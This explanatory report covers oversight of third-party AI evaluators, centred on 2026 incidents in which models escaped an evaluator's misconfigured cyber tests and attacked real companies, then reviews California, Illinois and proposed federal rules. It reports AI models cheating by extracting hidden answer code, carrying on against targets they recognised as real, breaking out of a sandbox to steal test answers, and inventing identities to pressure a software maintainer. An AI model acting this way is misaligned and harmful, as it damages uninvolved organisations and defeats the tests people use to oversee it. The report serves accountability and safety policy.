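# Regulatory oversight of third-party AI safety and security evaluators

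## What outside AI evaluators do, and what it means to regulate them

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards and is separate from the company that built the model. Most of the models come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Much of the testing happens in the last days or weeks before a release. Evaluators test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, whether it misbehaves when it works alone, and whether the filters around it hold up under attack. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, counts only a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

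In 2026 a faulty test at one of these evaluators, the Israeli company Irregular, let models from several competing developers reach the systems of real companies. No public authority was responsible for approving Irregular for this work, inspecting it or telling it to stop. The easiest way to see what such an authority could oversee is to follow one job from start to finish.

### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

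Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Irregular tested how well the model could hack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside evaluators first sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts in that post define confidential information broadly enough to cover the outputs of any unreleased model, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. OpenAI offers payment, which some evaluators decline.

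The two sides also agree on a testing period, which tends to be short. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such tests, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

The evaluator then gets access to the model, usually through an API, a connection over which the evaluator's software sends instructions and receives replies. The public version of a model refuses many hacking requests, which hides whether it could carry them out, so developers often supply a version with the refusals trained out or the filters switched off. For a test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, received the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which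 is the text it writes to itself while working out what to do.

The evaluator puts the model into an evaluation environment, meaning the computers, networks, tools and instructions used in the test. Irregular says each challenge on its platform gives the model a goal, a description of its surroundings, instructions for tools such as a command line, and a limited number of interactions. Challenges can range from one vulnerable program to a simulation of a whole company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario at the centre of the 2026 failures, in which the model plays accomplice to a malicious employee. It has to survey the firm's systems, find and use private keys, pull data out of a production database and try to avoid detection. Some environments have no internet connection, while others are deliberately connected because real attackers use the internet too.

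Irregular then typically runs at least thousands of simulations for one job, on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison, and finishes in about 48 to 72 hours. A single simulation can last hundreds of turns. The results also depend on the budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Irregular on this question, and its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one of the institute's tests improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

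Scoring can be simple. Irregular hides a "flag", a long random string that nobody could guess, in the test environment, and the model succeeds if the string appears in its commands or output. Harder tests need more judgment. The targets in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite are real phones, databases and networks with no planted weakness, so a model may get only partway in. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes one way Irregular gives credit for partial progress. Engineers install an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser should not be able to detect which other apps are on the device, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very likely got past the browser's limits.

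The evaluator then writes up the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a second suite of long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular judged that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

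OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, summarises these findings. It rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in OpenAI's own risk framework, and describes stronger safeguards to match. The definition of Critical depends on whether a model can defeat hardened targets, which Irregular had not seen Astra do. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours and wrote a working attack on the stable release of a browser. Irregular's result alone would probably not have led to a Critical rating. Irregular supplied one measurement, which OpenAI weighed against others before deciding the rating itself.

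### Capability tests, safeguard tests and audits

The Astra job was a capability test, in which the evaluator tries to draw out the most that a model can do. In a safeguard test, the evaluator instead leaves the model's protections on and attacks them, or checks what they let through. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models on that test refuse more than 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The distinction matters when interpreting results, because a low hacking score from a model that kept refusing is no evidence that the model can't hack.

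An AI auditor checks the developer's practices and claims against a law, a standard or the developer's own published commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and says auditors should see governance records and interview staff as well as probe models. In practice the categories overlap. METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, but OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and shared reports of internal incidents, and METR also commented on how well OpenAI monitors its own models.

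For a regulator, document auditors and cyber evaluators differ partly in the risks their work creates. An auditor who reads documents may leak a trade secret or miss a lie, while a cyber evaluator runs an AI system that is good at hacking and has its safeguards turned off.

Outside evaluators include companies, nonprofits and public institutes. Irregular, a venture-backed company, has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million, according to The Indian Express. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits. Apollo Research, another research organisation, specialises in testing whether models deceive their testers. One of its experiments gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that Apollo found signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected a test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. The UK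 AI Security Institute is the best-known public institute. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's purpose as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

### Two ways an evaluator can fail

An evaluator can give a wrong answer about a model. METR came close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and said so. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Sol cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Results can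 also be wrong if the model saw the test questions in training or if a missing file makes a task impossible. If nobody notices such errors, a developer could release a dangerous model with too little protection, or hold back a harmless one.

The other way an evaluator can fail is by letting a model harm people who never agreed to take part in the test, even if it measures the model accurately. This happened in the Irregular incidents. Government evaluators can fail this way too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models also acted on real outside services during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

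A rule against unreliable evaluation reports may do nothing to prevent security failures. In May 2026 OpenAI said a trustworthy report should contain the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, and checks for cheating and similar distortions. The list is sensible, but an evaluator could satisfy every item on it and still accidentally leave its test machines exposed to the internet.

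The scores also might not reveal the mistake. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and a fault that rare barely changes an average score. An inspector who checked only whether the results were accurate would have had little reason to look further.

Cutting every test off from the internet would protect outsiders, but Irregular argues that it would make some scenarios less realistic, in which case the score may understate what an attacker could do with the model. Irregular has an obvious interest in that argument, though the point about realism seems right. Some rules could both protect outsiders and make scores more accurate. Requiring more time for each job is a plausible example, since staff could use it to check the scoring and the network settings.

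### The vocabulary of accreditation

People who oversee testers in other fields use a few similar-sounding terms. The example of a medical blood-testing laboratory shows how they differ.

*Accreditation* is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a tester is competent and impartial for a stated range of work, called the *scope*. To accredit a laboratory for blood chemistry, for example, assessors visit it, watch the staff work, and send in samples whose values they already know. If the laboratory later takes up genetic testing, the accreditation doesn't cover that work.

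*Certification* usually covers the thing being tested or the way an organisation runs itself. For example, a certifier attests that a model of blood analyser or a firm's quality procedures meet a standard.

*Designation* and *licensing* are government decisions that allow a body to perform a role defined in law. A health ministry designates a laboratory by naming it to run the national screening programme for newborns. It licenses a laboratory by permitting it to test patients' blood where the law forbids testing without permission. A government can make accreditation a condition of either, but where the law requires a licence, an accredited laboratory still can't open without one.

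*Suspension* stops some or all of the recognised work for a time. Suppose a laboratory's potassium readings drift upwards and the accreditor suspends it for potassium tests. The staff can still measure glucose, and they can resume potassium tests once they have repaired the instrument and shown that it reads correctly. *Withdrawal* ends the recognition, and a laboratory that wants it back has to apply again.

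Proposals for AI already borrow these terms, sometimes loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes plans for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against particular claims or requirements. These plans involve two separate decisions, the government's to designate or license an organisation and the organisation's to certify a model. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialty endorsements, and above it an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

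### A check on developers and a shared supplier

If three hospitals use the laboratory in the earlier example, one badly calibrated analyser can mislead all three on the same morning, even though each has its own doctors and records. A patient who goes from the first hospital to the second for a second opinion gets the same error. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects several supposedly separate systems because they share a supplier, a component or a method.

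Rival frontier developers have their own security teams but share evaluators. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* says the company has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Indian Express also lists Meta as a customer. Irregular traces its customers' public disclosures to a single test scenario. If the scoring rule for that test gives too much credit, it will do so for every developer whose model takes the test.

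An evaluator is a check on developers and also a supplier that several of them depend on. The question for regulators is how to supervise evaluators as suppliers without making them a weaker check. They already look too weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the developers have "all the bargaining power". METR warns readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on non-public information. Regulation meant to address this weakness would give evaluators more time, deeper access and freedom to publish.

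As a supplier, an evaluator runs powerful models on infrastructure that the customer often cannot examine, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out. Regulation to address this would let someone inspect the evaluator and, if necessary, stop its tests. But stopping the tests would conflict with the aim of keeping an outside check on developers. Several developers would lose the same check at once, perhaps in the week before a release, and they could release anyway unless the law required the test.

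## The 2026 testing failures that reached real companies

The failures at Irregular came to light because of a separate accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped one of its own tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cyber tests to check whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations. All three had started in Irregular's test environments, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about them.

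On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had detected the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

### From one review to four disclosures

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and published its account on 4 August. Meta confirmed a breach on 5 August. A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed a company's internal systems.

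Google first commented publicly on 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had got into systems at three companies. Google had known since July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google thought the incidents didn't require public disclosure because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. That reason looks weak, because Gemini had already used guessed credentials to access three websites, according to the Google statement quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

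Irregular has since confirmed that all four companies were describing the same issue and that it told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Anthropic, however, found the breaches itself and told Irregular.

Sources disagree on when the break-ins happened. Constantin places them all in May, which fits Google's account but conflicts with Anthropic's, whose first three cases go back to April. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates Meta's to early July. It also reports that in September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, which also took place at Irregular with internet access left open by mistake. If those dates are right, models were getting out of Irregular's tests over at least five months before anyone noticed.

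| Developer | When the break-ins occurred | How the developer learned of them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One case in January 2026; three more from April onwards | Its own review found three on 23–24 July; it told Irregular on 27 July and added the January case in September | 30 July; September for the January case |
| OpenAI | OpenAI gives no date | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
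| Meta | Early July, according to EconoTimes | Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Google says it detected them in July; Qazinform reports that Irregular informed it at the end of July | 18 September |

### Sealed tests with an open connection

Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. OpenAI's models were also told they had no internet access, but in both cases the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while OpenAI describes a misconfigured testing environment. Meta, in a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), attributes the error to Irregular alone.

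According to Irregular, a naming error as well as the open connection contributed to the attacks in the scenario with the malicious employee. Its engineers invented a name for the target company and, as they usually do, checked whether anybody was using it, but they missed a little-known real domain. The model's instructions contained both the invented name and the internal network addresses of the simulated company. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation. In four of Anthropic's runs, however, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, discovered that a real company with the same name was reachable online, and attacked that company instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact it found.

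Anthropic's other two cases from July came from different scenarios. In one, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the other, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic describes the techniques in all three cases as basic.

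Falsely telling Claude it was offline probably did as much damage as the internet connection itself. Cyber tests often include realistic details, so a model told it is offline has little reason to think a realistic website is real. Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The company now thinks a clear list of which systems were in and out of scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet.

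The models responded differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then reasoned its way to the view that it wasn't. An unreleased research model stopped once it had worked out that its target was real, and Google says Gemini did too. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's later assessment also described biased reasoning and reckless behaviour by the models. The setup made the incidents possible, but a more careful model would have avoided them.

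Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. The rate in the faulty environments was probably higher, because the review covered Anthropic's cyber evaluations generally and Irregular is only one of its outside partners.

Nobody has published the number of companies affected. Anthropic's July account describes three unnamed organisations, OpenAI describes one website, Meta one company and Google three. That makes eight, not counting Anthropic's January case, but Irregular says different models attacked the same domain, so the true figure may well be lower.

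### Why the Hugging Face breach is a different case

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the test environment was highly isolated and that models could use the network only to install software packages through an internal proxy. The models found and combined vulnerabilities to escape, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. State attorneys general (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions, and that OpenAI learned its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

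The models at Irregular did not have to break through any barrier, because the connection was already open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing.

Some press accounts conflate the two. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (2026) presents the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's cases and Meta's as one pattern across three developers. It omits OpenAI's incident at Irregular, which is the OpenAI case that belongs with Anthropic's and Meta's. Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude hacked three organisations during internal evaluations by exploiting weaknesses in the test environments, but Claude had used an open path out of an outside evaluator's system. WUWM (2026) did explain the difference.

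An inspector at Irregular might have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach the internet from a test machine. But inspecting outside evaluators would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was testing its own models in its own environment.

### Irregular's post-mortem and its critics

Two days after Meta's confirmation, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other customers had the same problem. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and the company couldn't go into further details, but that there were "no current open issues" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If the later reports are right, Irregular had already told Google about its three cases by then.

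Irregular published its post-mortem later in August. It says all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario and was resolved before Anthropic disclosed it publicly. Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the logs, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It reports no active issues but describes its audit as unfinished.

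Security specialists were unimpressed by Irregular's postmortem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. Irregular gave a rate, but neither a total nor the number of simulations needed to calculate one. It also gave no dates, didn't name anyone responsible for the fixes, and set no criteria for outsiders to judge whether the fixes had worked. Woodward concluded that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

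He also found three explanations for the clash of names. Irregular attributes it to a human oversight, adds that the real domain was obscure, and elsewhere warns that somebody can register a matching domain after a test has been built. These call for different remedies, and Irregular's proposal to recheck names before every run directly addresses only the last. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec criticized Irregular's remarks on how hard its logs are to monitor, saying that monitoring them is essentially the job.

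The developers' own accounts support much of this criticism. Anthropic says each of its first three cases involved a different scenario, so a single scenario can't account for them, and a matching company name doesn't explain a malicious package on a public registry. Irregular says its post is mainly about the case with the matching name, but the post's opening summary makes the broader claim. Irregular also wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google didn't comment publicly until September.

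The Record's article faults Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the outside parties affected. This criticism seems unfair, because Irregular's post says that affected parties were notified, although it doesn't say who they were or when they were notified.

Confidentiality agreements may have kept Irregular from saying much more. They would explain why it named no customers, but they explain less convincingly why it gave no total, which it could have done without linking any incident to anyone.

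### The UK AI Security Institute's account of its own failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same weeks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

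AISI's rate of ten runs in 122 isn't comparable with the far lower rates reported from Irregular. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and errors in some prompts made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity.

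AISI noticed much sooner than Irregular or its customers did. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour it had stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. AISI concedes that it relied on general security monitoring, had no tool for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

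AISI took longer than Irregular to notify OpenAI. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, whereas Irregular told OpenAI two days after being alerted by Anthropic.

AISI and Irregular differed most clearly in what they published. AISI named the models and gave the dates and the numbers of runs and actions. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a 35-page technical report sets out five possible contributing factors. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. The figures are still AISI's own, but others could show them to be wrong. For example, AISI would need to correct its count if Anthropic's records contained an eighteenth action by Mythos 5. Irregular's phrase "a handful of cases" is so vague that it would be hard to disprove from any record.

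Circumstances may partly explain this. AISI had only 122 runs to review, far fewer than Irregular has for a single job, and it had no competing customers paying for its work.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It then resumed most of the work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the changes, but AISI itself set the conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them.

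### How far "common-mode failure" fits

Four rival developers used one supplier, and a model from each reached real systems through what Irregular calls the same issue. This appears to be a common-mode failure. Constantin concludes that the lesson is about managing suppliers rather than what models can do, because the cause was one misconfigured test environment and not four developers losing control of four models.

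The label needs two qualifications. The first concerns what the cases had in common. It must have been the open connection, because the badly chosen company name explains only some of them. Irregular hasn't said whether many tests inherited one wrong setting or whether staff made the same mistake several times. One wrong setting could be corrected once for everybody, but a repeated mistake would point to weak procedures, and correcting the tests already known to be faulty wouldn't protect later ones. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended "for the specific tests", which slightly favours the repeated-mistake explanation.

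The developers also had their own chances to catch the fault. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before testing, watching the logs during the tests, and reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. It says both it and Irregular fell short. OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular. Google says it detected its own case, but only in July, about two months after the tests.

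Anthropic had some ability to catch these failures as a customer, because it had the transcripts and found worrying ones on the first day it looked. SC Media reasonably notes that customers see little of an evaluator's infrastructure. Irregular also reasonably argues that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, with the real breaches often hundreds of turns in. But Anthropic was only asking whether a supposedly offline model had reached the internet, which is a much narrower task than spotting every kind of bad behaviour in such logs, which may be very hard.

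"Common-mode failure" is a good description of how the developers were exposed, but a weaker one of why nobody noticed, apparently because several customers each accepted the same assurance without testing it. An authority that supervised only the evaluator would address the faulty environment, but developers could still accept assurances without testing them.

### What has appeared since

Lahav discussed the failures publicly at a Bloomberg event in London on 3 November. He blamed human error and time pressure and said the problem was solved "during the same day where everything happened". The break-ins spanned several months, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of them. Bloomberg noted that he had so far disclosed few technical details.

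In August Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, but as of 3 November it had no publication date, according to EconoTimes. The results of the full audit don't appear to have been published either. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. Such a review could establish a good deal about how Claude behaved, but it wouldn't be an inspection of Irregular's systems.

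No regulator appears to have published a finding on Irregular. The known official questions went to developers. On 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta about whether its own safeguards and containment were adequate, although Meta had blamed its evaluator. The state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is the closest thing to an official response on testing practice. It is addressed to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, so it covers firms like Irregular as well as developers. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, verifying containment before resuming work, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government.

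## What laws and contracts now require of AI evaluators, and what is missing

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 is voluntary. Binding rules are coming, but most apply to developers, and the American ones that cover outside assessors have not yet taken effect. In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. Over the summer Illinois passed a law requiring large developers to hire auditors from 2028. A bill in Congress would create a federal licence.

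Legislators wrote all of these laws mainly for people who examine a developer's policies, records and controls. A company like Irregular, which runs hacking tests on its own machines, often falls outside the laws' definitions or only just inside them.

### California's voluntary designation

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, will let the state designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and supply any documents the agency needs to check the application. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. An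 IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

By the same date the agency needs procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take six matters into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
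- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

If an evaluator left its test machines connected to the internet while telling customers they were offline, that would be a cybersecurity lapse and arguably a competence problem.

The cybersecurity item was a late addition. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 1 July, lists only the other five matters. The version that passed on 30 August had all six. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed their breaches at Irregular between those dates, so the incidents may have prompted the change, but that is a guess from the timing.

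The earlier version would also have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise for every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission. It requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to consider existing standards.

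SB 813 expressly lets developers build and release models without hiring an IVO, so a suspended IVO would lose its title but could keep working. If California had designated Irregular and then suspended it in August 2026, Irregular could have kept testing for any developer still willing to send it models. Developers do have one reason to care about the title, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

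A designated IVO reports to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and lists changes to its governance, funding and application details. The law doesn't require the IVO to report accidents or breaches.

It's also unclear whether a company like Irregular could become an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. Measuring how well a model hacks is not clearly such an audit. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register, which suggests that legislators meant to allow technical evaluators. The agency will probably have to settle this when it writes its criteria.

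### California's compulsory register

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, comes closer to a compulsory licence but covers fewer types of work. Under the statute in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. It uses the same definition of a covered audit as SB 813. An evaluator could probably still run Irregular's hacking test in 2029 without registering, because Irregular's tests measured what models could do so that developers could make their own risk decisions, which probably falls outside that definition.

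The agency registers auditors without examining their competence. An auditor supplies its contact details, certifications, a description of itself in at most 500 words, and an operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

A registered auditor does have duties, though. It can't audit its own work, or assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the matter under audit. It must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. It must disclose in its reports what it could not assess, and keep the supporting records for at least ten years. If its published details become materially inaccurate, it has 90 days to correct them.

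The agency can investigate after receiving a complaint of misconduct, which anyone can submit through its website. It may then obtain the information it reasonably needs. It can remove an auditor from the register for a violation, after giving written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix or contest the problem. For licensed accountants, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

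Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the state, or retaliate against those who do. This protection is the closest thing to a warning system in either California law. An engineer who noticed an open connection during a covered audit could report it if leaving it open broke the duty to follow industry standards, but neither the engineer nor the company would be required to report it.

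### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July the Assembly committee noted that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite many attempts. It blamed the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and to what standard. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had made the same complaint in a letter that called the AI auditing industry virtually non-existent. California responded by creating rules for auditors first, while Illinois began by requiring audits.

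Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A committee analysis puts the threshold for qualifying at $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

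Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadren reads it as covering the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of model risks and mitigations, which sounds more technical. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes part of the provision, limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor could complete the audit without testing a model.

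The auditor's own duties mostly concern the quality of its work. It must show competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those standards are hard to identify for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. The auditor's report must also name the people who worked on it, explain how they handled conflicts of interest, describe the methods, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

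The committee's summary describes no licence or register for these auditors. The developer chooses the auditor, and the state attorney general and the Illinois emergency management agency can read the report. An Illinois audit could cover a case like Irregular's only indirectly, through the developer. If the developer had promised in its framework to keep dangerous tests contained, the auditor could ask it once a year how it had checked the machines it rented or borrowed from others.

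### The federal licence proposed in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would go much further. The text, dated 22 July 2026, still has blanks for the bill number and committee, and it creates no duties unless Congress passes it.

The bill would require anyone acting as an IVO to hold a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. "Very large" frontier developers, a category that includes companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would have to retain an IVO for continuing assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Existing developers would have a year to comply, starting when the first IVO with capacity to take on work receives its licence. Even if Congress passed the bill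 immediately, the first compulsory assessments might not begin until 2028.

An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. The plan would have to cover the applicant's benchmarks, technologies, methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications, as well as how it will prescribe corrective action and keep up with new technology, but the bill does not list how the applicant will contain the models it tests.

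#### Which evaluators would need a licence

An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist. The subcontractor would take on all of the IVO's obligations for that part, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. A company like Irregular could therefore do assessment work under this system without a licence of its own.

Developers could still hire testers directly. Section 4 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk that its models will exceed its risk thresholds. Irregular's work for OpenAI fits that description, and the bill requires no licence for it. The same hacking test would therefore fall inside or outside the licensing system depending on who ordered it. The bill also requires no licence for the separate compliance audit that large developers would need each year.

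#### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary's rules would have to list findings that require the government to revoke an IVO's licence. The bill gives six as a minimum:

- The plan in the IVO's application is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.
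- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5.

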